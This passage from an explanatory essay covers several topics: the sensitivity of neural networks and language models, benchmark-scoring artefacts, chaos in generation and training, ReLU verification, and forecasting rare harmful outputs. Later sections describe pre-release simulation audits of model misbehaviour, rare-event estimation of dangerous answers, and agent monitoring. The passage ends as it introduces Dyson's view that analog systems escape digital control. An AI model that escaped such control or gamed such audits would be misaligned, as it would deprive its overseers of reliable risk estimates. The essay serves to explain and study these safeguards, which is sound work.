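Some of the reported variation comes from the programs that mark the answers. Suppose a test labels its options A to D, and the marking program compares only the probabilities of those four letters. If a different prompt leads the model to write out the correct option in words, the four probabilities no longer reflect its answer, and the program may mark the answer wrong.

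Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, compared this kind of scoring with scoring by a second language model, which judged whether each answer was right. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the instructions. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% under the older scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points across the 12 versions. Under the second model's scoring, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became much more consistent.

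For mathematics problems, a conventional marking program that recognised equivalent expressions, such as 1/2 and 0.5, gave results about as steady as the judge's, so a judge isn't always necessary. Letting the model write its answer can also help. *Bits or permutations?* cites a study in which, when written answers and first-token probabilities disagreed, the written answers were more stable under reordering.

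These results cast doubt on the largest figures from 2023, since Sclar and colleagues mainly compared the probabilities of fixed options. They found even larger differences when they checked whether the written output began with the expected answer, but that method is just as likely to reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. GPT-4o's sharp drop in performance with a question mark may have a similar cause.

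The scoring doesn't explain everything, though. Hua and colleagues had people mark a sample of the answers. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong across the 12 versions of the instructions. For the other 27%, at least one version changed the result. The researchers see the agreement as evidence that models are stable, which is reasonable for average scores, but a user with a single question would care more about the 27%.

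### Whether newer models vary less

Newer commercial models seem less sensitive to stray characters. In *Brittlebench*, extra characters around the prompt lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 by less than 2 points, and those of the six open models by between 5 and 22. Claude Opus 4.5 also had the smallest average loss of all eight models, at 2.6 points. GPT-5 lost 5.1 points on average, more than Qwen3 32B, a much smaller open model, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee stability.

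Robustness to typing errors has improved little. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, wrong-key errors lowered the score of GPT-4o, from 2024, by 8.0 points and that of GPT-5.4, from 2026, by 9.3 points without extended reasoning. Swapped letters lowered the scores by 6.0 and 5.0 points, respectively. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents. Across 15 models released over 24 months, accuracy had risen greatly but reliability had improved only a little, and the more accurate models were still highly sensitive to rephrased prompts.

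The trend may also depend on the developer. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) studied deliberate prompting techniques, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning, in programming tasks. The techniques made less difference in newer GPT models but often made more difference in newer Qwen models.

### Is this behaviour analog?

Neural networks resemble Dyson's description of analog computing in that they tolerate most errors. Random noise hardly affected the digit classifiers, and filler words hardly affected the language models. Smoothness explains part of this tolerance, because where the slopes are modest, a small shift in the input numbers changes the scores only slightly and usually leaves the answer the same. Smoothness explains less for text, where every edit is a jump, so a language model's tolerance for rewording must come largely from training on many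 ways of saying the same thing.

But digital programs can respond smoothly too. A program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit turns 20 degrees into 68 and 20.1 degrees into 68.18. Its Jacobian is 1.8, which is also its Lipschitz constant. A balance is an analog device, but it can respond abruptly. When its two sides carry almost equal weights, a single grain can tip it from one side to the other.

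In conventional software, a small change to the input often changes the output greatly. On a Unix computer, the command "rm *.tmp" deletes the temporary files in a folder. With one extra space, "rm * .tmp" deletes all the ordinary files in the folder, because the asterisk now stands alone and matches every name. Cryptographic hash functions turn a text into a fixed-length string of bits, and changing one character of the text changes about half of those bits. These programs are still digital and deterministic.

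A language model usually handles small mistakes better than conventional software does. If a user types "delte the temporary files", the model will probably interpret the request correctly, whereas a Unix shell will return an error because there is no command called "delte". However, users can look up what a space does in a conventional program's manual, while no manual lists the misspellings that change a language model's answer.

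## Whether language models are chaotic

A stray comma can change a language model's answer, and so can a rounding error when two tokens are almost equally likely. Several papers from 2026 call this sensitivity chaos, a word with a narrower meaning in mathematics than in everyday speech. In mathematics, a chaotic system applies a deterministic rule repeatedly, its state stays within fixed bounds, and two states that start very close together typically move apart exponentially.

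Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, write the growth of a tiny difference δ as

‖δ(*t*)‖ ≈ ‖δ(0)‖ × exp(λ*t*)

where *t* counts the steps and λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which the two states separate. If λ is positive the difference grows, and if it is negative the difference shrinks.

A standard example of chaos is the logistic map, originally a model of insect populations. It replaces a number *u* between 0 and 1 with μ*u*(1 − *u*), where μ is a fixed setting. With μ = 4, suppose one run starts at 0.3 and another at 0.300001. After 10 steps they are still close, at 0.0434 and 0.0430. After 20 steps they are at 0.942 and 0.033. The Lyapunov exponent is about 0.69, so the difference doubles at each step on average, and 20 doublings turn a millionth into about one. It can't grow further because both numbers stay between 0 and 1. Every run that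 starts at exactly 0.3 gives the same sequence.

With μ = 2.5, the same rule isn't chaotic. Both runs settle at 0.6, and near that value each step halves the difference between them. Chaos also requires more than an exponentially growing difference. The balances of two savings accounts that start at €1,000 and €1,001 and earn 5% interest move apart exponentially, but they grow without limit and are easy to predict.

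### What a language model repeats

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) distinguishes three repeated processes in a language model: the layers of a forward pass, the generation of tokens, and the weight updates of training. Some experimental systems add a fourth by feeding a blend of tokens back into the model instead of a single chosen token.

| Process | One step | Number of steps | Can a very small difference reach the next step? |
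|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | One layer transforms the activations | Fixed, between 6 and about 100 | Yes, unless rounding removes it |
| Ordinary generation | The program picks a token and adds it to the text | Up to the length limit | Not through the chosen token, but possibly through the stored context |
| Continuous feedback | The program feeds back a weighted average of tokens | As many as the operator wants | Yes, unless rounding removes it |
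| Training | The program adjusts the weights | Often many thousands | Yes, unless rounding removes it |

A forward pass fits the definition of chaos poorly. A Lyapunov exponent is the average rate at which small differences grow when one rule is repeated over a long run, whereas a forward pass ends after a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights. Researchers can still measure how a difference grows from layer to layer, as Jaca and his co-authors did in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. The difference grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed roughly level through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers, rather than growing exponentially throughout.

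They also varied the size of the initial change. In the level stretch, the effect was proportional to the initial size raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007. A power of 1 would mean that doubling the change doubles the effect, which is how any smooth function responds to small changes. The exponent 0.993 is not a Lyapunov exponent and is not evidence of chaos.

Suppose a model generates text with greedy decoding and takes only a fixed number of recent tokens as input. There are finitely many texts of that length, so the model must eventually return to one it has already processed, and then repeat itself forever. Strictly speaking, that rules out chaos. But a laptop running the logistic map also has finitely many states, and its numbers still behave chaotically for a long time. With the vocabulary and context window of the larger gpt-oss model, the number of possible texts has about 695,000 digits,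 so we can infer little from eventual repetition about an answer of a few thousand tokens.

Some models, however, quickly start repeating themselves, which is the opposite of chaotic behaviour. Farid studied 12 such loops in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and calculated the probability that random sampling would break each one. At low temperatures, this probability fell roughly as exp(−*gap*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature and *gap* is the repeated token's logit minus the next-highest logit. With a gap of 3, this factor is about 5% at temperature 1 and 0.25% at temperature 0.5. The text therefore rarely leaves the loop unless the sampling is random enough.

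Even the smallest edit to a text replaces a token, so researchers who want smaller changes alter the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that the program looks up for each token.

### Tiny changes within one forward pass

In *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (April 2026), Islam, Villarreal and colleagues reported that language models "exhibit universal, scale-dependent chaotic behaviors". They made tiny changes to the embeddings of prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller gpt-oss model, then looked at the final hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model calculates its logits. Most of the tests used float32.

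Most changes to the input had no effect because rounding removed them, but occasionally one more tiny step made the hidden state jump. Islam and colleagues divided the size of each output change by the size of the input step. The median ratio was exactly zero, while the mean ranged from about 260,000 to 8.8 million, depending on the model and prompt set.

Slopes in the millions come mainly from dividing by extremely small steps. A kitchen scale that rounds to whole grams can produce a slope that large. If an object weighs just under 100.5 grams, one more microgram can change the reading from 100 to 101. The slope is then one gram divided by a millionth of a gram, or a million, yet the reading is never wrong by more than half a gram. Similarly, if the hidden state jumps by 0.0001 after a step of 0.00000000001, the slope is 10 million.

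The absolute changes were small. The largest drift in the hidden state was 0.0146 in one combination of model and prompts and below 0.0004 in the other three. The average margin between the two highest logits ranged from 0.54 to 0.98. The minimum margin matched the average to four decimal places in three combinations and was 0.50 in the fourth. These figures appear to be averages over prompts, so individual prompts may have come closer to a tie, but they provide no evidence that the tiny changes usually affect the chosen token.

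Islam and colleagues tested what happens near a tie by shifting the embedding of "The capital of France is" until the top two tokens had nearly equal logits. They moved the embedding in steps of 10⁻¹⁰ across a square grid and recorded which token had the highest logit at each point. Between 15.4% and 16.3% of neighbouring pairs of points had different top tokens, and the areas with the same top token formed hundreds of separate patches. A straight boundary across the 201-by-201 grid would separate only about 0.25% of neighbouring pairs, so the real boundary is extremely ragged.

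The ragged boundary is real and explains why nobody can predict the outcome of a near-tie by reasoning about the network's smooth mathematical function. But the experiment deliberately started at a tie and moved by at most 10⁻⁸ in each of two directions, so it can't show how often ordinary prompts produce near-ties. The earlier measurements of token flips suggest that the great majority of tokens don't involve one.

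Two further results point to rounding as the cause of the steepest slopes. When Islam and colleagues repeated the measurements in other formats, the effect moved to larger changes in bfloat16, which is coarser, and to smaller ones in float64, which is finer. They also averaged several runs with slightly different noise, which removed most of the rounding error and left the network's ordinary sensitivity. The estimated slope for the France prompt was above 900 without averaging and fell to about 600 with 10 runs, close to the 615 that the Jacobian gives as the steepest slope of the network's underlying function at that input.

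Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, describes a way to tell chaos from rounding noise. A true Lyapunov exponent stays the same as the starting difference shrinks. If rounding noise dominates, the estimated exponent keeps rising, because the noise doesn't shrink with the starting difference. The slopes that Islam and colleagues measured depend on the step size in much the same way.

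They also suggest that numerical instability may explain failures in systems where several AI agents work together, citing other papers that report failure rates of 23% and 31%. Their own experiments include no agents. An agent can also fail because of a misunderstood instruction, a faulty tool or a poor plan, so testing this suggestion would require changing only the arithmetic and counting the failures.

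### When the choice of a token discards a difference

A single pass can't show whether differences build up over a long answer. Jaca and his co-authors studied this with greedy decoding in the same 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model. They shifted the prompt's embeddings by a total length of 0.00035 or 0.0004, had the model generate an answer from both the original and the shifted embeddings, and compared the hidden states token by token.

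In about 90% of the pairs, both versions wrote identical tokens at first. The distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank during this stretch, which gives a negative Lyapunov exponent over it. Then one version picked a different token, and the two quickly moved far apart. The researchers tried to fit an exponential curve to the distances, but the fits were generally poor because the distance grew in jumps. They give no numerical exponent for the paths and instead measure the number of tokens before the first difference. They acknowledge that discrete tokens prevent a robust overall estimate of the exponent.

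The pattern follows from how a program passes information from one step to the next. If the logits differ slightly between two runs but both pick "mat", the program looks up exactly the same list of numbers for that word, and the difference in the logits disappears. In the logistic map, by contrast, every digit of the old number affects the new one.

The model carries forward its KV cache as well as the chosen tokens, and an altered prompt leaves slightly different numbers in that cache. Every later token depends on those numbers through attention, so even after a long run of identical words, the difference can change which token is chosen when the choice is close.

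Jaca and his co-authors tested this route by limiting how many recent tokens the model could attend to:

- With a window of one token, no difference could pass from one position to another, and the texts never separated.
- With very small windows, they separated almost at once, because the altered tokens made up most of what the model could see.
- With medium windows, the two versions wrote enough identical tokens to fill the window. The altered prompt then dropped out of view, and the texts stayed the same.
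- With large windows, the prompt stayed in view and the texts separated later on.

This is good evidence that the stored context carries the difference, but it doesn't show that the difference grows exponentially there. Chu and colleagues saw no such growth before the words first differed. Both studies are consistent with a small, persistent difference that has no visible effect until two candidate words have nearly equal scores.

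Similarly, a commuter who leaves home one second later usually arrives at work at the same time, but occasionally misses a train and arrives half an hour late. The arrival time is very sensitive to the departure time when the commuter would only just catch the train, even though no delay grows exponentially along the way.

Jaca and his co-authors offer other evidence for chaos. They plotted when each path returned close to an earlier hidden state. In the last layer, the plots contained many short diagonal lines, which appear when two stretches of a path stay similar and then separate. They also estimated the dimension of the paths, which measures how the paths fill the space of possible states. The last layer's results resembled those of low-dimensional chaotic systems, while the first layer's resembled those of random vectors. The pattern in the last layer broke down when the program sampled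 at temperature 0.6.

These results show that the hidden states have structure, but ordinary features of text could produce some of the same patterns. The researchers observed, for instance, that a list with a repeated format brings the model back to similar states. Two passages on one subject will also resemble each other until the subject changes. The evidence on whole paths comes from a single small model, and Jaca and his co-authors present it as support for the possibility of deterministic chaos. It strongly supports sensitivity to small changes, but the exponential growth required by the definition remains unproven.

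### A loop that feeds back a blend of tokens

Jones studied a system without the step that discards small differences. Suppose the probabilities are 0.67 for "mat", 0.24 for "floor" and 0.09 for "roof". An ordinary program would pick one word. Jones's program takes 67% of the list of numbers for "mat", 24% of the list for "floor" and 9% of the list for "roof", adds them up and feeds the result back into the model. The rule is

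*F*(*x*) = Σᵢ *pᵢ*(*x*) *eᵢ*

where *x* is the blend fed in, *pᵢ* is the probability the model then gives to token *i*, and *eᵢ* is that token's embedding. The prompt stays fixed, and each new blend replaces the previous one, so the text doesn't get longer. The same rule therefore acts on a state of the same size at every step, as the mathematical definition of chaos requires.

A simplified case shows why temperature matters. It has two tokens, whose embeddings are the single numbers 0 and 1, and one logit leads by 1. If the gap between the logits changes slightly, the blend changes by *p*(1 − *p*)/*T* times as much, where *p* is the leading token's probability and *T* is the temperature. At temperature 0.1, this factor is about 0.0005 because one token has almost all the probability. At temperature 1, it is about 0.2. At temperature 10, it is about 0.025 because dividing by the temperature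 weakens every change. A full model multiplies this effect by its own sensitivity to the blend. Jones found chaos mainly at moderate temperatures. In four long tests, it appeared between roughly 0.6 and 1.9, with stretches of regular behaviour within that range.

Jones tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights from three families, Qwen2.5, OLMo-2 and Llama 3. He changed the temperature and often also used steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state without changing its weights. Depending on these settings, the loop either settled into a repeating cycle or wandered without repeating. In the region of settings he studied most closely for the smallest model, about 30% of the points counted as chaotic, meaning the exponent exceeded 0.001 and the program found no cycle of up to 32 steps.

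These loops closely resemble the logistic map. As Jones raised the steering strength, one cycle of three steps became a cycle of six, then 12, then 24, and eventually became chaotic. The gaps between successive doublings shrank by a factor that approached Feigenbaum's constant, about 4.6692, as they do in the logistic map. The last ratio Jones measured was 4.6688. Rounding noise alone would hardly produce such an orderly sequence, so this is much stronger evidence of chaos than a large slope at one input.

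Jones then ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops twice each, changing only the batch layout between runs. The most probable tokens eventually differed in 173 of the chaotic loops but only 7 of the periodic ones. When he kept the layout fixed, every run matched its repeat bit for bit. The chaotic loops were strictly deterministic, but they amplified the small differences from adding numbers in a different order. Batch-invariant kernels would remove those differences.

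This clear contrast depended on the high precision of float64. In bfloat16, nearly all the loops, including the periodic ones, separated within one or two steps. A periodic loop pulls nearby states back towards its cycle, but not reliably when rounding moves the state too far at each step. Language models usually run in formats closer to bfloat16, so the contrast between 173 and 7 doesn't apply to ordinary use.

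Jones proved that three periodic loops in the smallest model exist and attract nearby states. He used interval arithmetic, in which the computer calculates with ranges guaranteed to contain the exact values, so rounding can't invalidate the result. Two of these loops exist under identical settings, so the starting point can decide which one appears. One has "is it" as its most probable text, and the other repeats "The existence" after a blank line. For one of these two loops, the proof guarantees attraction only within about 10⁻²⁰⁵ of the loop, although simulations suggest that much more distant states also end up there.

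No comparable proof exists for the chaotic loops. Jones labelled them chaotic based on runs of limited length, and some later settled into a cycle. Of 192 loops sampled from each of two main sets, 176 in one set and 143 in the other had still not done so after 100,000 steps. Jones is the study's sole author, and AI agents wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted text under his direction. He has made the code and records public, but an independent replication would be valuable.

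Choosing the most probable token at each step can produce perfectly regular text even when the underlying probabilities never repeat. In one test, 65 of 182 chaotic loops repeated exactly the same sequence of most probable tokens for 2,000 steps. In the clearest case, the most probable token at one point in the cycle was a double line break, whose probability kept varying between 0.235 and 0.254 without repeating.

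### What the loop says about ordinary chatbots

Jones states that "ordinary sampled generation with a growing context is a different system". An ordinary chatbot adds one token to its context at each step, and it often draws that token at random. His results show that a language model's network can produce chaos when a program connects its output to its input in a particular way, but not that a chatbot answering a question is chaotic.

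An experimental technique called Soft Thinking uses a similar loop, feeding blends of tokens back into a model while it reasons, though it keeps the growing context. Jones had Qwen2.5-7B answer 256 school mathematics problems under different batch layouts. With Soft Thinking, 21% of its answers changed, compared with 2.3% for ordinary greedy reasoning. But the model answered only 22% to 30% of the problems correctly with Soft Thinking, compared with 89% with ordinary reasoning, so many of the changed answers may have been unstable guesses. In a version that fed back only the most probable token, 17.6% of the answers changed, which suggests that blending wasn't the main cause.

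In three reasoning models, the comparison was much closer:

| Model | Answers changed with Soft Thinking | Answers changed with ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.5% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28.9% | 21.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 19.5% | 19.9% |

Nearly all of these changes occurred on problems where the model reached its length limit in at least one run. When it finished both runs, changing the batch altered 3 of 480 answers with Soft Thinking and none of 477 with ordinary sampling. The wording of the reasoning may well have changed even when the answer did not.

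Jones also checked whether chaos in the loop predicts errors in ordinary answers. On 4,000 multiplication problems, Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts whose loops were chaotic, but the gap disappeared after he accounted for problem difficulty. Hard problems evidently tend to have chaotic loops, perhaps because the model spreads its probability over more tokens. He found no sign that the chaos itself caused wrong answers.

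### Training as a repeated process

Training comes closer to the definition of chaos than writing an answer does, because a program updates the same weights over and over without forcing them into a discrete choice. In its simplest form, each update is

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = *θ*ₜ − η × (slope of the error at *θ*ₜ)

where *θ* stands for the weights and η for the step size. If every update uses all the training examples, this rule is deterministic. In practice, programs usually use a random batch of examples each time, so the rule changes from step to step unless someone fixes their order.

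Farid gives an example with one weight *u* and the error (*u*² − 1)²/4, which is smallest at *u* = 1 and *u* = −1. Near either point, each update multiplies the weight's distance from that point by about 1 − 2η, where η is the step size. With η = 0.4, the distance shrinks to a fifth at each step. With η = 1.1, the multiplier is −1.2, so the weight overshoots and moves away until it alternates between two values. Larger step sizes lead to cycles of four or more values, and at about η = 1.6 the weight moves chaotically between the regions around the two minima.

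Something similar can happen in a transformer, the type of network used for most language models. Farid trained a very small one on all its examples at each step. At one step size, its error alternated slightly up and down as training continued, and at larger step sizes the oscillation became irregular. Farid cites a 2021 study by Cohen and colleagues, which found that such full-batch training tends to move towards the border of this instability and stay there while the error keeps falling, though unevenly. So a network can learn without its weights approaching a minimum smoothly.

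In 2021, Cecilia Summers and Michael Dinneen compared several sources of variation in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, and found that each made the finished networks differ from one another by a similar amount. Even changing a single bit in the starting weights led to very different final weights. Removing one source of randomness therefore hardly makes training runs more alike, because any remaining source is enough to make them diverge.

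The step size can matter just as much. Farid trained a small network with one hidden layer, using separate step sizes for its two layers, and mapped which combinations worked. The boundary between successful and failed training was jagged, and it stayed jagged when he magnified part of it 25 times. This repeated an earlier finding by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. Near such a boundary, a slightly different step size may not give a similar result, although combinations well inside the successful region are much safer.

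These findings show that training can be extremely sensitive, and in simple cases chaotic. It's harder to say whether training a large language model is chaotic in the strict sense. The data and step size change during the run, and the run ends after a limited number of updates, so there is no single fixed rule whose long-run exponent could be measured.

Different weights also don't always mean different behaviour. In the small network worked out by hand earlier, swapping the two middle neurons along with their connections would change the list of weights but leave every score the same. Separately trained networks usually differ by more than such a swap, and they disagree on some inputs, but their average accuracy may still be nearly the same. A company that retrains a model therefore can't assume that the new version will give the same answers as the old one, even if their test scores match.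 But all users of any one version get the same function, however sensitive its training was.

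## Whether a deterministic network can be predicted and controlled

Running an exact copy of a deterministic network on the same input gives the same output, but a prediction has to be made without repeating that computation. This requires either finding a shorter calculation or predicting something less detailed than the exact text the network will write.

### When a computation has no shortcut

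The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram has argued since the 1980s that, for many simple programs, the only way to learn what the program produces after a million steps is to do about a million steps of work. He calls this computational irreducibility. His best-known example, Rule 30, acts on a row of black and white cells. If a cell and its right-hand neighbour are both white, the cell takes its left-hand neighbour's colour in the next row. Otherwise, it takes the opposite of that colour. Starting from a single black cell, the middle cell is black, black, white, black, black, black, white and white over the first eight rows. Wolfram found no repeating pattern in the middle cell's colours in far longer runs.

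Another rule makes a cell black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. From the same start, the pattern is symmetrical, so the middle cell's neighbours always match. The middle cell is therefore white in every row after the first, including row one billion. Both rules are deterministic and easy to run, but only the second has an obvious way to work out the middle cell's colour without running every row.

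Irreducibility is a thesis, supported mainly by the fact that people have looked for shortcuts and found none. In 2019, Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether there is a shortcut for finding a cell in the middle column of Rule 30. Even if there is none, rougher forecasts remain possible. About half of the middle cells in long runs are black, so an observer can estimate how many of the next 1,000 will be black without knowing the colour of any particular cell.

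A small language model can often predict the next few tokens of a much larger one. In 2022, Yaniv Leviathan and colleagues at Google had a small model guess several tokens ahead, and the larger model then checked all the guesses at once. This made the larger model two to three times as fast, which was possible only because the small model often guessed correctly. A quick forecast can therefore replace much of the slow computation, but the wrong guesses can't be identified until the larger model checks them.

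### Checking every input at once

For safety, a guarantee about a whole range of inputs is more useful than a forecast for one. The hand-worked network is small enough that such a guarantee can be proved in a few lines. If the first input is between 1.9 and 2.1 and the second is between 0.95 and 1.05, the first middle neuron's activation is at least 0.4, and the second neuron's total is negative, so its activation is 0. "Cat" therefore scores at least 0.8 and "dog" at most 0.6, so the answer is "cat" for every input in the range. The guarantee fails if the ranges widen to 1.8–2.2 and 0.9–1.1, because inputs of 1.8 and 1.1 give "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.7.

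Larger networks are harder to check because of ReLU, the rule that replaces negative totals with zero. If some inputs in the range make a neuron's total positive and others make it negative, a checker may have to consider both cases. Two such neurons give four combinations, while 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds a solution in every case. A fast method for one such problem would give a fast method for all of them, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

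The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Suppose a puzzle includes the condition "A or B or not C", with 1 for true and 0 for false. A neuron can compute

1 − max(0, 1 − *a* − *b* − (1 − *c*))

which is 0 if A and B are false and C is true, and 1 otherwise. The network has one such part for each condition and adds up the results. (Extra neurons force the inputs to be close to 0 or 1.) If the puzzle has 50 conditions, asking whether any input makes the output 50 is the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution. A fast checker for all ReLU networks would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly.

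This result describes the worst case. Running the network on one input is still easy, and many networks that engineers build may be much easier to check than one constructed to encode a puzzle. A checker can also save time by returning "unknown" in hard cases, and developers can train networks in ways that make them easier to check.

Katz and his co-authors showed that the worst case needn't arise in practice. They tested 45 prototype networks that output turning advice to help an unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons, but the program could ignore many of them during its search. Among other properties, they proved that the networks never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is sufficiently close and on a collision course. Such a proof covers every combination of distance, direction and speed within the stated limits, which test flights could not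 do. It doesn't cover a sensor that gives the network the wrong distance.

### What verification tools can handle

Since 2020, researchers have compared verification tools in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe networks of very different sizes:

| Task | Parameters | Input numbers that can vary |
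|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences for chatbot safety | 4,000 | 30 |
| Advising aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| Classifying small pictures with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Generating road images and checking the distance to a vehicle | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| Classifying photographs | 138 million | Up to about 150,000 |

Tool developers, other researchers and companies proposed these problems, and the tools did not solve all of them. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 cases in the main part of the competition, proving the required property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082. Like the leading tools in general, it calculates upper and lower limits for each layer, as in the cat-and-dog example, and splits the problem into smaller cases when the limits are too loose.

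The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. A network with 68 million parameters may be manageable if only five inputs can vary, each within a small range, while even small transformers are hard. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the competition's image-classifying transformers, deliberately kept them to two or three layers. The tools had to show that the classification stayed the same when every colour value could shift by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image.

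In 2025, the organisers noticed for the first time that a counterexample found on one machine could fail on another because the two machines rounded floating-point results differently. They scored the competition once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of one millionth. Similarly, a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not apply to the rounded calculation that a chip performs. Some tools, such as PyRAT, are designed to take rounding into account.

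The larger gpt-oss model has about 1.5 million times as many parameters as the competition's vision transformers. Researchers offer other kinds of guarantee for such language models, according to *Vertex-Softmax* (2026). One method certifies a filter that screens prompts before they reach the model. Others give statistical guarantees for a given mix of prompts, and still others monitor an agent and enforce explicit rules about its actions. None of these proves what the network itself will do in the worst case. In October 2026, *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) still described certifying such models as a fundamental challenge.

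Faster tools would solve only part of the problem. A rule such as "never report clear of conflict at this distance" translates directly into limits on a few numbers, but nobody knows how to translate "never give dangerous advice" into limits on logits, because the same sentence can be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another.

### Forecasting rates

Developers can often predict how frequently a model will do something without predicting any single answer. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI does this before releasing a model. The company takes past conversations, removes identifying details and cuts each one off before a reply. The new model writes the next reply, and an automated audit checks the replies for misbehaviour. If 12 of 100,000 replies contain a certain fault, the forecast is 12 per 100,000, which OpenAI can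 compare with the rate it measures after release.

For GPT-5.4, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* correctly forecast the direction of change 92% of the time among kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. According to a blog summary, The Daily Pac's *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of about 10. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. When OpenAI included all kinds of misbehaviour and compared the method with assuming that the old model's rate would continue, the results were mixed, according to the same summary. This is plausible, since assuming no change works well for kinds of misbehaviour whose rate doesn't change.

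Very rare behaviour needs a different approach, because a sample may contain no examples of it at all. Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used the fact that a prompt can have a small chance of producing a harmful answer even if it has never done so. For a sample of prompts, they calculated this chance directly from the model's token probabilities. They found that the chances for the most dangerous prompts follow a regular pattern:

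−log *Q*(*n*) ≈ *C* × *n*⁻ᵏ

Here *Q*(*n*) is the level that one prompt in *n* exceeds, and *C* and *k* are constants that the researchers fit to the ten most dangerous prompts in the sample. Suppose one prompt in 100 has more than a 10⁻⁸ chance of producing the harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has more than a 10⁻⁶ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold increase in *n*, one prompt in 10,000 will exceed 10⁻⁴·⁵, and one in 100,000 will exceed about 10⁻³·⁴, or 1 in 2,400. The researchers can thus estimate the danger from 100,000 prompts after testing 1,000.

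They tried this on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes and models tested, 72% were. That margin is wide, since with a forecast of 1 in 1,000, the true value could be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. But a simpler statistical method did worse and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs.

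Most of these tests measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method was right 75% of the time about whether the most dangerous prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

Small chances also add up. If 500,000 prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 39%. People can decide that this risk is too high without knowing which prompt will produce the harmful answer.

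### Estimating the rarest failures

Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed to estimate a small rate. The tester samples from a distribution in which harmful answers are more common than in the original model, then corrects for the difference. Suppose the true rate of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000, and the altered distribution makes it 1,000 times as likely. About 100 of 1,000 samples will then be harmful. Each is counted as a thousandth of an answer, so the estimate is 0.1 in 1,000, which equals the true rate of 1 in 10,000.

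*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested this on a set of harmful requests. For most requests, 1,000 samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones. The comparison provides little evidence about rates far below 1 in 10,000, because 10,000 ordinary samples would usually contain no failures that rare.

Methods for estimating how often even rarer failures occur are still unreliable. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that existing methods can return an estimate of exactly zero or be consistently too high or too low. Their alternative approaches the failure in stages. If one case in ten gets past each stage, six stages correspond to one case in a million, but the program only has to find one-in-ten cases at each stage. It moves towards a failure in small steps by changing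 the activations inside the network, because text can't be changed gradually.

Engineers may also want to see what a rare failure looks like. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for producing realistic examples of a chosen behaviour. None of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline, which collects genuine examples by ordinary sampling and then trains the model to produce more. That baseline is of little use when the failure is too rare to appear in ordinary sampling.

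### When conditions change

All these forecasts assume future use will resemble the sample. Suppose a model makes a certain mistake in 1% of programming conversations and 0.01% of others. If programming makes up 10% of its use, the overall rate is about 0.11%. If a new product raises that share to 40%, the rate rises to about 0.41%. The original forecast is then too low by a factor of almost four, even though the weights and the error rate in each kind of conversation haven't changed.

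Jones and his co-authors studied only changes in the number of prompts, not in the kind. They expect past prompts to be representative for many risks, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may try new things as models improve. OpenAI's simulation has a similar limit, because its conversations come from people using an earlier model. An audit can also miss misbehaviour it wasn't designed to detect. In a January 2026 post, OpenAI accepted that some failures will appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

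Insurance companies face the same problem. They can predict the number of car accidents next year fairly well without knowing who will crash, but a new kind of car or an unusually icy winter can make the forecast wrong. Changing conditions limit predictions about any system, whether it is analog or digital.

### Dyson's three laws

Dyson's 2019 essay goes further than saying that networks are hard to predict. Dyson expects analog systems to escape the control of digital programming, and bases his view of AI on three laws:

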